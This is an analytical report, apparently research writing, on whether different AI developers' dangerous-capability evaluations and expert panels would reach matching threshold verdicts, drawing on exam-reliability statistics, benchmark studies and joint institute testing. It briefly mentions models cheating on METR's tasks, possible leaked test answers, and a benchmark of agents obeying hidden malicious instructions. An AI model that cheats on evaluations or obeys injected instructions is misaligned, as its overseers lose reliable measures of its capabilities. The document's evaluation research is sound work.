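Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015), in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, used the same method on 147 medical students in Heidelberg, who had to pass two written exams and a practical one. A student who failed any part failed overall, just as a model is judged "above" under the "any" rule if any test puts it above the threshold. Failing was rare, and "above" verdicts may be just as rare. Each part had a reliability above 0.75, which many exam boards would accept.

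The estimated agreement between two equivalent sets of exams was 94.7%, but kappa was only 0.47. Slightly more than half of the students who failed one set would have passed the other. The estimates also suggest that 2.3% of students truly fell short in at least one subject, whereas 5.3% failed, so only about 36% of the failures were deserved. The combined verdict had a higher kappa than the separate parts, which ranged from 0.33 to 0.41, although examiners sometimes warn that the least reliable part controls the reliability of an "all must pass" exam. Only seven students failed, so these figures depend heavily on the assumed normal curve.

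Heidelberg also let students retake each part twice. If they learned nothing between attempts, the retakes would raise the share of unqualified students who passed from 17% to 53% and lower the share of qualified students who failed from 3.5% to 0.2%. Similarly, a developer that retested a model after every above-threshold result and accepted any below-threshold result would miss many more real crossings in order to avoid a few false alarms.

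The weights and rules used to combine scores can also change the verdict. *A Bootstrap Procedure for Estimating Decision Consistency for Single-Administration Complex Assessments* (Brennan and Wan, 2004) describes a hypothetical examinee who scores 50% on multiple-choice questions and 69.2% on written ones. With equal weights the total is 59.6%, below the 65% needed to pass. The examinee would pass if the written part had at least 78% of the weight, or if 65% on either part were enough.

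Brennan and Wan also estimated that about 91% of the 129 examinees who took a real licensing exam would get the same verdict on two new versions of it. The exam had 80 multiple-choice and 8 written questions, weighted 60 to 40. Their bootstrap method simulates a new version by resampling each examinee's answers separately within each question type. Splitting the written questions into two types raised the estimate from 90.7% to 91.3%, because the new versions then resembled the original more closely. If every written question were its own type, an examinee's written score would never vary between versions. A dangerous capability suite with one long exercise of each kind has the same problem, so resampling would make its verdict look more stable than it is. Brennan and Wan warn that their estimates may be somewhat too high even for ordinary exams, and an older method gave 86.5% for this one.

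### The rules inside the policies

Developers seldom publish a formula for combining results, but their threshold definitions imply parts of one. In the policies that METR compares, Meta bases its thresholds on whether a model would uniquely enable "any of the threat scenarios" it has identified, which is an "any" rule. Google DeepMind defines each level as the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to cause the harm, which is an "all" rule. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research combines the two. A model can cross it by replacing all of the company's researchers at competitive cost, or if progress has doubled and automation plausibly caused the doubling.

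These choices make some sense. If an attack requires five skills, a model that lacks one of them may not help much, and if there are two separate routes to an attack, either one is enough. But for their verdicts to match, developers have to agree on which skills an attack requires. If one developer thinks laboratory skill is essential and another thinks an attacker could hire someone for it, they will reach different verdicts from the same test results.

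Developers often run their tests in stages. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes the usual order. Developers first check whether the new model is weaker than one they have already judged safe. If it isn't, they test for specific bottlenecks, meaning abilities whose absence would stop an attacker. If they can't find any remaining bottleneck, they simulate much of the attack from start to finish, for example by asking novices to carry out a harmless version with and without the model.

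A model can get a "below" verdict at any stage of this sequence, so it gets an "above" verdict only if it crosses the threshold at every stage. If each stage correctly flags a dangerous model 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, three stages together catch it only 86% of the time. Some developers add precautionary safeguards after the bottleneck tests, while others could wait for the simulation. These developers would respond differently to the same results if a model had no bottleneck left but did badly in the simulation. The Forum notes that developers often run the stages in parallel or out of order, so the real rule may be looser than this.

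Test scores are also used in different ways. An early-warning score prompts the developer to investigate further but does not settle the verdict. Google, for example, repeated some of its cyber tests after Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered a warning. A rule-out test is meant to show that a model is safely below the threshold, so a model that isn't ruled out has not necessarily crossed it. An indicative threshold is a score, chosen in advance, that suggests a crossing without proving it. OpenAI's 50% mark on its protein test worked roughly this way. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations used to assess each biological threshold from "additional informational assessments". If the informational tests don't count towards the verdict, moving a test from one list to the other changes the rule for reaching it, even if every score stays the same.

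### Who decides

Anthropic's specialists write a Risk Report covering all its publicly released models, and the company asks their colleagues to look for weaknesses in the method and gaps in the evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, receive the decision and the internal feedback. They must approve the report themselves if Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

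The reports use test results as evidence in a larger argument. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the case that misaligned models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe rests on eight numbered claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. If the conclusion needed all eight claims to be true, and each was independently 95% likely, the chance of it holding would be only about 66%. Some of the claims are backups for others, so the real figure could be higher, but a reader who doubts one claim can't easily tell how much that weakens the conclusion.

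OpenAI gives more of the work to a committee, its Safety Advisory Group, which recommends safeguards and approves the threat models behind each threshold. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before it is released to the public. The advisory group may review the decisions at each step, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but the wording leaves it unclear which cases reach either body.

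Other developers have written down less. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave twelve companies a median score of 0% for having a dedicated executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75%, and no other company scored above 25%. The researchers also found that most policies use phrases such as "as appropriate" for important steps and do not make clear who has the final say. They scored documents, not behaviour, so some companies may have better procedures than they publish.

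### Higher scores, same verdict

Anthropic reached its biological verdict on Claude Mythos 5.2 largely by judgement rather than calculation. Most scores in the November exercise had improved, and 14 of the 16 people on the rare-earth assignment thought they could not have finished in time without the model. The best report came from a team of bacteriophage experts. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

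Suppose a developer had treated two of these results as tests, with cut scores of most participants being unable to finish without the model and a feasibility score of 5. Mythos 5.2 would have reached the first and missed the second. It would therefore be above CB-2, the upper biological threshold, if reaching any one cut score were enough, and below it if the model had to reach them all.

Anthropic had set no such cut scores. According to the system card, as quoted by thezvi, Anthropic found the model very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging what was new or which technical details mattered, failures it called "subtle yet pervasive". Anthropic had reasoned similarly about Opus 5.5. A disqualifying weakness works like an "all" rule, but the experts' list of necessary abilities is partly unwritten.

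The verdict was probably right. thezvi agrees with it, although he describes Anthropic's method as "a function of vibes" and doubts that it will catch a model that is really about to cross the threshold. Some teams had trouble with the software around the model, which may have lowered their results. If so, the experts were judging the product as well as the model, and a determined attacker might not have the same trouble.

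OpenAI reached its first verdict on Astra using several days of evaluation results "in addition to expert assessments", according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It announced the verdict the next day, while it was still running benchmarks.

### Does judgement help or hurt?

Critics of expert judgement object that two groups of experts may reach different verdicts from the same results, whereas developers who apply the same formula to them always agree. Judgement also makes it easier for people who benefit from a "below" verdict to find reasons for one.

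Defenders of expert judgement reply that the formula would sometimes be badly wrong because test scores can mislead. Earlier sections described test answers that may have leaked into training data, models cheating on METR's tasks, refusals that lowered a model's score, and biology tests that had become too easy. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a model can gain a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, while looking weaker on older benchmarks. Subject experts then have to decide whether the new ability changes the risk.

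Both sides can be right, depending on how often the tests are flawed. Suppose sound tests give the right verdict 95% of the time and a hidden flaw reduces this to 5%. Assume also that experts at each developer catch a flaw 80% of the time but overturn one in five verdicts from sound tests for no good reason, and that the developers' errors are independent.

| | Right verdict, scores only | Right verdict, with experts | Developers agree, scores only | Developers agree, with experts |
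|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound tests | 95% | 77% | 90.5% | 65% |
| Flawed tests | 5% | 81% | 90.5% | 69% |

Adding expert judgement lowers agreement in both rows. When the tests are flawed, however, the verdicts reached without experts usually agree, but mostly on the wrong answer. With these invented numbers, experts make verdicts more accurate overall only if more than about 19% of cases involve a serious flaw. Better experts would lower that figure, and experts who strongly prefer one answer would raise it.

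If experts at two companies both want to release their models and both lean towards "below", they will agree more often but miss more models that are above the threshold. Outside reviewers are the obvious remedy, and Anthropic requires them to have no financial interest in the company. But its policy makes external review mandatory only if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that Anthropic itself has found to be above the threshold for automated AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review in other cases.

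A better compromise is to use the experts earlier, to repair flawed tests, decide which abilities are necessary and choose the combination rule before anyone sees the results. OpenAI did part of this when it built a new set of tasks because it suspected that Astra had been exposed to the answers to ExploitBench. Experts won't foresee every problem, so they still need the power to overrule the result, but they can be asked to record the verdict the rule would have given and their reason for departing from it.

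### Would two panels agree?

None of the works discussed here compares the verdicts of two expert panels on the same dangerous capability results. The closest comparison is thezvi's reading of the Mythos 5.2 system card, in which he agreed with Anthropic on CB-2 but disagreed on automated AI research. Part of that disagreement was about which evidence counted. METR's estimate of the pace of research concerned a different internal model, but thezvi considered the two models similar enough for the estimate to matter.

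One reader and two thresholds are far too few to estimate a rate of agreement. thezvi had also read Anthropic's conclusions and reasons before giving his own verdict, so his agreement on CB-2 is weaker evidence than an independent verdict would be. Agreement from Anthropic's external reviewers will be weaker evidence for the same reason, because they have 30 days to comment on the company's finished report.

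Anthropic concedes that one actor's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It would prefer third parties to judge the safety arguments of every frontier developer, and countries to align their standards of evidence. A single panel judging all developers would remove the differences between companies' own experts, but it could still judge two similar models differently, and any blind spot it had would affect the whole industry.

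## How far do existing AI test suites agree, and how could verdict agreement be tested directly?

Nobody seems to have published a study that runs two developers' dangerous capability suites on the same models and compares the verdicts, so the evidence on agreement is indirect. Researchers have run many public tests on one group of models and compared the rankings, developers have reported scores on different versions of one virology test, and government institutes have run the same cyber tests together. Most of these results suggest weaker agreement than readers would expect from the tests' names, though few involve models near a capability threshold.

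### Rankings on public benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models. Seventeen tested general abilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 tested safety topics such as bias, privacy and whether a model refuses harmful requests. The researchers left out four that barely separated the best model from the median one, and four whose results depended on how models formatted their answers. For each pair of the remaining 48, they calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

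Benchmarks of general ability mostly agreed, whatever skill they were meant to measure. Two reasoning benchmarks ranked the models about as similarly as a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark did. Safety benchmarks often disagreed, even when they covered the same topic. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many pairs of benchmarks had correlations that were near zero or negative.

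The researchers also used item response theory to analyse individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted one statistical model in which a single ability explains an AI model's answers on both, and another in which each benchmark has its own ability. They then measured how much better the second predicted held-out answers, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. For pairs on the same topic, the gain was 0.012 for general-ability benchmarks and 0.032 for safety benchmarks. It was largest, at 0.062, when one benchmark rewarded refusing harmful requests and the other penalised refusing harmless ones.

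Neither group of benchmarks is a good stand-in for a dangerous capability suite. The safety benchmarks mostly measure how a model behaves, while a capability threshold concerns what it can do, whether or not it normally does it. The general-ability benchmarks do measure capability, but the open models among the 53 ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and benchmarks tend to agree across such a wide range of models. The correlation would probably be much lower among models near a threshold, as it was among one year's strongest models in the earlier example.

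Desai and colleagues found that the correlation between two benchmarks depended more on whether they shared a format than on whether they shared a topic. The formats were multiple choice, written answers that must match a key, and written answers marked by an AI judge. Sharing a format had an effect of 0.275, compared with 0.138 for sharing a topic. When the researchers distinguished only between AI-marked benchmarks and all others, the format effect rose to 0.526 and the topic effect disappeared.

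Two biology suites that both use AI-marked written answers could therefore agree for reasons that have little to do with biology, and a multiple-choice suite could disagree with both. Most of the benchmarks covered loosely defined safety topics, so topic may matter more for a subject as specific as virology.

### Persuasion tests

Persuasion is closer to a dangerous capability, since the EU's Code of Practice names harmful manipulation among the risks that developers must assess. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) adapted nine published tests to a common set-up and ran them on the same fifteen models in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*. In one test the model plays a con artist who tries to get money out of a target. In others it rewrites a text to make it more persuasive, or tries to persuade someone to eat less meat. Two of the nine come from OpenAI's safety testing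 of its o1 model. One AI model played the target wherever a test needed one, and a second did all the judging.

Seven models came first on the nine tests. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. The average rank correlation between the eight tests that gave stable results was 0.25. By the arccos formula, two tests with that correlation would give conflicting verdicts on about 42% of models if both thresholds were at the median, compared with 50% for two unrelated tests.

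Random variation between runs explains little of the low agreement. The eight tests had reliabilities between 0.82 and 0.99, and correcting for the remaining error raised the average correlation only to 0.29. But the tests differed a lot in design. The five tests of honest persuasion correlated moderately with each other (0.56), while the three tests of manipulation had an average correlation of 0.03 with each other.

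Agreement was also lower among the strongest models. The average correlation was 0.35 among the ten smaller models that the researchers ran themselves and 0.00 among the five frontier models. Five models are too few to estimate a correlation well, but one would expect a lower correlation among them if the agreement came mostly from differences in general ability.

Refusals caused part of the disagreement. The researchers scored a refusal as zero, the same as an attempt that persuades nobody, and excluding refusals raised the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.34. Some refusals were harder to spot. In one test the model has to write a paragraph supporting a false claim, and GPT-5.6 Sol instead corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did argue for the claim, it convinced the target 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. Counting only paragraphs that supported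 the claim raised this test's average correlation with the others from −0.26 to 0.38.

A low score on the released version of a model can thus mean that the model is a poor persuader or that its safety training works. If a developer tests a version without safety training and an outside body tests the released version on the same tasks, the developer could reach a verdict of "above threshold" and the outside body "below threshold", even if both run the test correctly.

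Dementaviciute and colleagues capped each message at 512 tokens in a test where the model argues for a wrong answer in a debate. When they regenerated the answers without the cap, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.21 with the old one. This was the only one of the nine tests with unstable results, and the cap seems to have caused much of the instability.

All of these results come from adapted versions of the tests with AI targets, which may not respond as people do. The adapted tests shared a target and a judge, which probably made them agree more than the originals would have.

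### Rankings turned into verdicts

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared benchmarks for AI agents, meaning models that use tools to carry out tasks. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task the model completes. InjecAgent measures whether it obeys malicious instructions hidden in material it reads, and R-Judge asks it to spot unsafe behaviour in records of other agents' work. The first two measure behaviour, and R-Judge is nearer to a test of ability. Eighteen models had valid results on all three. (A fourth benchmark, AgentDojo, had results for only five.)

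The published scores can be turned into verdicts by counting the upper half of the models on each benchmark as "safe". On AgentHarm, ten models count as safe instead of nine because two tie at the cutoff. The R-Judge score used here is the share of harmless records that the model correctly judged harmless.

| Benchmarks compared | Models with conflicting verdicts |
|---|---|
| AgentHarm and InjecAgent | 11 of 18 |
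| AgentHarm and R-Judge | 9 of 18 |
| InjecAgent and R-Judge | 8 of 18 |

Coin tosses would produce about nine conflicts. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score but the worst R-Judge score. It did badly on R-Judge because it judged almost every record unsafe. Its AgentHarm score may partly reflect low capability, since an agent that attempts a harmful task and fails looks as safe on that test as one that refuses. A capability suite would correctly put such a model below the threshold.

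Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the benchmarks measuring different things, not to a fault in any one of them. They object to using one score in place of another, and regulators would run into the same problem if they assumed that two suites were interchangeable because both have "cyber" in the title.

The study also shows that correlations based on a few models can be misleading. Across the first seven models, AgentHarm and R-Judge had a rank correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between acting safely and judging accurately. Across all eighteen, the correlation was +0.02. When the researchers drew seven of the eighteen at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in magnitude.

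### Two versions of one test

Developers sometimes appear to use the same test but use different versions of it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three included SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI and Google DeepMind used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. Anthropic used the much harder version that SecureBio recommends, in which the model has to pick out every correct answer.

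The choice can change which models look different. On the easier version, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. When SecureBio tested them on the harder version, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. (The early version also had slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole change.)

With a cut score of 40% on the harder version, o3 would be above the threshold and o1 below it. The two models have the same score on the easier version, so any cut score gives them the same verdict. Two developers using different versions would therefore disagree about one of these models, whatever cut score the developer with the easier version chose. SecureBio's human experts took the harder version, so their average of about 22% is not a fair standard for a model that took the easier one.

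Two teams can also rank models differently when they use the same questions. Desai and colleagues compared their results with those of HELM, an earlier large benchmarking project, for three models and fourteen benchmarks. On ten benchmarks the average rank correlation was 0.74. On the other four it was 0.25, probably because HELM had shown the models worked examples and the newer study had not, which affected how the models formatted their answers. These averages are rough because, with only three models and no ties, a rank correlation can take only four values (−1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1).

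Readers can only notice such differences if developers describe their tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, which they developed with 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. It asks a developer to state, among other things:

- which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out
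- the type of question and how it is scored
- which version of the model took the test, which safeguards were active and how testers elicited its abilities
- how many times the test was run and how uncertain the result is
- what would show the developer's conclusion to be wrong

When details are too dangerous to publish, STREAM recommends giving them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and printing that body's statement in the report.

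Reed and colleagues checked the three reports, all of which predate the standard. Google DeepMind's report met at most 5 of the 19 relevant criteria for any one benchmark, even counting partial credit, and Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23. OpenAI's met 11 of 20 for one benchmark and 8 of 22 for another. None gave full details of elicitation, so an outsider could not have rerun the tests faithfully, and none stated concretely what would overturn its conclusion.

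STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests. Two developers could both meet every criterion and still use different cutoffs. But the difference would at least be visible, and most of the information its criteria cover would also be needed to compare two suites.

### Institutes testing together

Government institutes have come closer than companies to jointly testing the same models. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise by a network that includes institutes from Singapore, Japan, the UK and the European Commission. The network has presented these exercises mainly as a way to improve testing methods, and it did not name the models in the report.

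In the cybersecurity part, institutes from the UK, the EU and Australia ran two openly available models, "E" and "F", on two sets of hacking puzzles. Cybench has 40 professional-level tasks and Intercode has 79 easier ones. All three started with the same settings, including ten attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each then changed different settings, such as the temperature, the prompt, the tools or the token limit, while keeping the rest fixed.

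The choice of benchmark affected success rates the most. With the standard prompt at a temperature of 1, model E succeeded in about 68% of attempts on Intercode and 11% on Cybench, while model F succeeded in 57% and 8%. Changing the prompt or removing a tool had no statistically significant effect overall. Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, although the institutes warn that stronger models might benefit.

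An effect can be small on average and still change a verdict near the cut score. On Intercode, model E scored 67.5% with the standard prompt and 62.0% and 62.8% with two alternatives. A cut score of 65% would have put it above the threshold with the first prompt and below with the others. Temperature mattered more. Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, while model F barely changed. (The report's list of key findings gives these two results the other way round.)

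Some failures came from the test environment. One Intercode task named a file incorrectly, which caused four of the ten attempts at it to fail. A keyword search found signs of problems such as missing files or network errors in 40% of model F's failed attempts and 13% of model E's. Some of those tasks could still be solved in other ways, but errors like these would lower a model's score on one developer's suite without affecting its score on another's.

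The exercise compared set-ups rather than institutes, keeping the models and tasks the same, whereas two developers' suites differ in their tasks, set-up and cut scores all at once. Its results therefore give a rough idea of how much disagreement the set-up alone can add. Two models were also too few to say much about whether Cybench and Intercode would sort models in the same way, though model E did better on both.

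In the other part of the exercise, Singapore ran two models as agents on tasks involving fraud or leaks of private information, in English and eight other languages. Annotators from the participating countries marked each run as a pass or a fail, and two AI judges marked the same runs. One judge disagreed with the annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient than the annotators, but both were stricter on the Chinese runs.

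Disagreement on single tasks affects the verdict on a model only if it mostly goes one way. If a judge wrongly passes 10% of tasks and wrongly fails another 10%, the pass rate stays the same, but if it wrongly passes 20% and wrongly fails none, the pass rate rises by 20 points. The human judges also sometimes disagreed with each other, for example on whether sending personal data to a doctor without removing the name was harmful. Canada's analysis gives one model's English pass rate as 57.1%, and France's gives 60%. Seah and colleagues don't explain the gap, which may come from how each team counted tasks that nobody could assess.

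### A direct study

The missing study would have to run every suite on every model. Otherwise, differences between the models could look like differences between the suites.

The developers would first choose one threshold that they word in nearly the same way, such as the lower biological one. Before anyone sees a score, each would give an independent host a written record of its cut score, its rule for combining results, its guard band and its elicitation plan. Where experts decide the verdict, each developer's experts should reach it without knowing the other developer's verdict. Otherwise, a developer that learned it was the only one to say "above" would be tempted to find a reason to change its mind.

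The models should lie around the threshold, across a range wide enough to include both cut scores. Choosing them by their score on suite A would bias the comparison, because some would be close to A's cut score only through luck. Researchers could use a third test to choose them instead. Developers could also supply versions of a model saved at different points in its training, which would give a series that crosses the threshold.

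Each suite should run at least twice on each model, to show how often it conflicts with itself. Let *pA* and *pB* again be a model's chances of being judged "above" on suites A and B. The chance that the two suites conflict, minus the average chance that a suite conflicts with itself, is:

(*pA* − *pB*)²

If *pA* is 0.8 and *pB* is 0.3, the two suites give conflicting verdicts 62% of the time, while two runs of the same suite conflict 37% of the time on average. The difference, 0.25, is the square of the gap between *pA* and *pB*. If this difference is near zero for all the models, the suites conflict with each other hardly more often than repeat runs of one suite do, and longer tests would help. If it is large, the developers need to change a cut score or the tasks.

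The direction of the conflicts would help in choosing between those two remedies, because one-sided conflicts suggest a cut mismatch. Even six conflicts in the same direction would be fairly strong evidence of one, since that would happen only about 3% of the time if both directions were equally likely.

The researchers should also publish all four cells of the table of verdicts, and compare the suites with a dummy test that always returns "below". In a similar check on R-Judge, Wang and colleagues found that answering "unsafe" to everything would score 0.690 on its main measure, higher than five of the 21 models they tested.

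### How many models

If the two suites agree on all *n* models, and those models are independent draws from the group of interest, the lowest true agreement rate still plausible at the 95% level is 0.05^(1/*n*). The same calculation applies to a model that fails every task.

| Matching verdicts | Lower 95% bound on the agreement rate |
|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 74% |
| 20 of 20 | 86% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |
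| 19 of 20 | 78% |
| 92 of 93 | 95% |

Two tests could agree on all ten models in a study and still conflict on one in four models overall. To support a claim of at least 95% agreement, a study needs 59 models with no conflicts, or 93 with one.

The lower bound on agreement is weaker for "above" verdicts. If suite A puts ten of twenty models above the threshold and suite B agrees on all of them, the bound for those ten is only 74%. The models also won't be fully independent. Twenty versions from one training run might behave almost like one model, which is why Desai and colleagues calculated uncertainty by resampling whole families of models.

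Far fewer than 59 independent models are close to any dangerous capability threshold. A small study is still worth running because it can expose serious disagreement. If the true agreement rate were 70%, the tests would agree on all ten of ten models only about 3% of the time, compared with about 35% if the rate were 90%. Ten matches would therefore rule out very poor agreement but leave a regulator unsure whether agreement was good or merely fair.

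Developers could test their method of matching two suites' cut scores on more models by setting practice cut scores at a lower level of capability, where many openly available models fall on either side. Success wouldn't prove that the real cut scores match. Failure would be more informative, because a method that can't match two suites using many models is unlikely to do so using five.

### Access, secrecy and cost

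Developers would have to provide versions of their models without the safeguards that cause refusals, or the study would repeat the problem in the persuasion tests. Few companies would give such a model to a competitor. They would also be reluctant to share their test tasks, because some are dangerous in themselves and a model trained on them would look more capable than it is. Whoever hosts a model can usually see the questions it gets, so none of the developers involved should host the models.

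A government institute is the obvious host. It could hold the models and the suites, let each developer's staff set up their own suite, and publish only the verdicts and the counts of conflicts. STREAM's arrangement for sensitive details, in which an independent body vouches for what the public cannot see, would suit this well. Given the environment problems in the joint exercise, each developer would first run its suite on a model it had already tested, to check that the host's computers gave roughly the same score.

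The computing for short questions would be affordable. The comparison of 56 benchmarks took about 1,050 hours on one type of high-end chip, but Desai and colleagues excluded anything that needed several turns of conversation or human graders. Tests of agents use far more computing. The two sets of hacking puzzles in the joint exercise have 119 tasks in total. With ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, one pass could use nearly 3 billion tokens. Two suites of that size, each run twice on 20 models, could use about 240 billion. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, that is about $480,000, though the real figure would be lower because many attempts end early.

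Human participants would cost more and are harder to find. Anthropic's bacteriophage exercise used 16 participants for one model. Running it on 20 models would take 320 suitably trained people, and a second run would take 320 new people. A first study would probably have to run the automated tests on all the models and the human exercises only on the three or four closest to the threshold. The verdicts on the other models would then lack some of the evidence developers normally rely on, so each developer should say in advance how it would reach a verdict without it.
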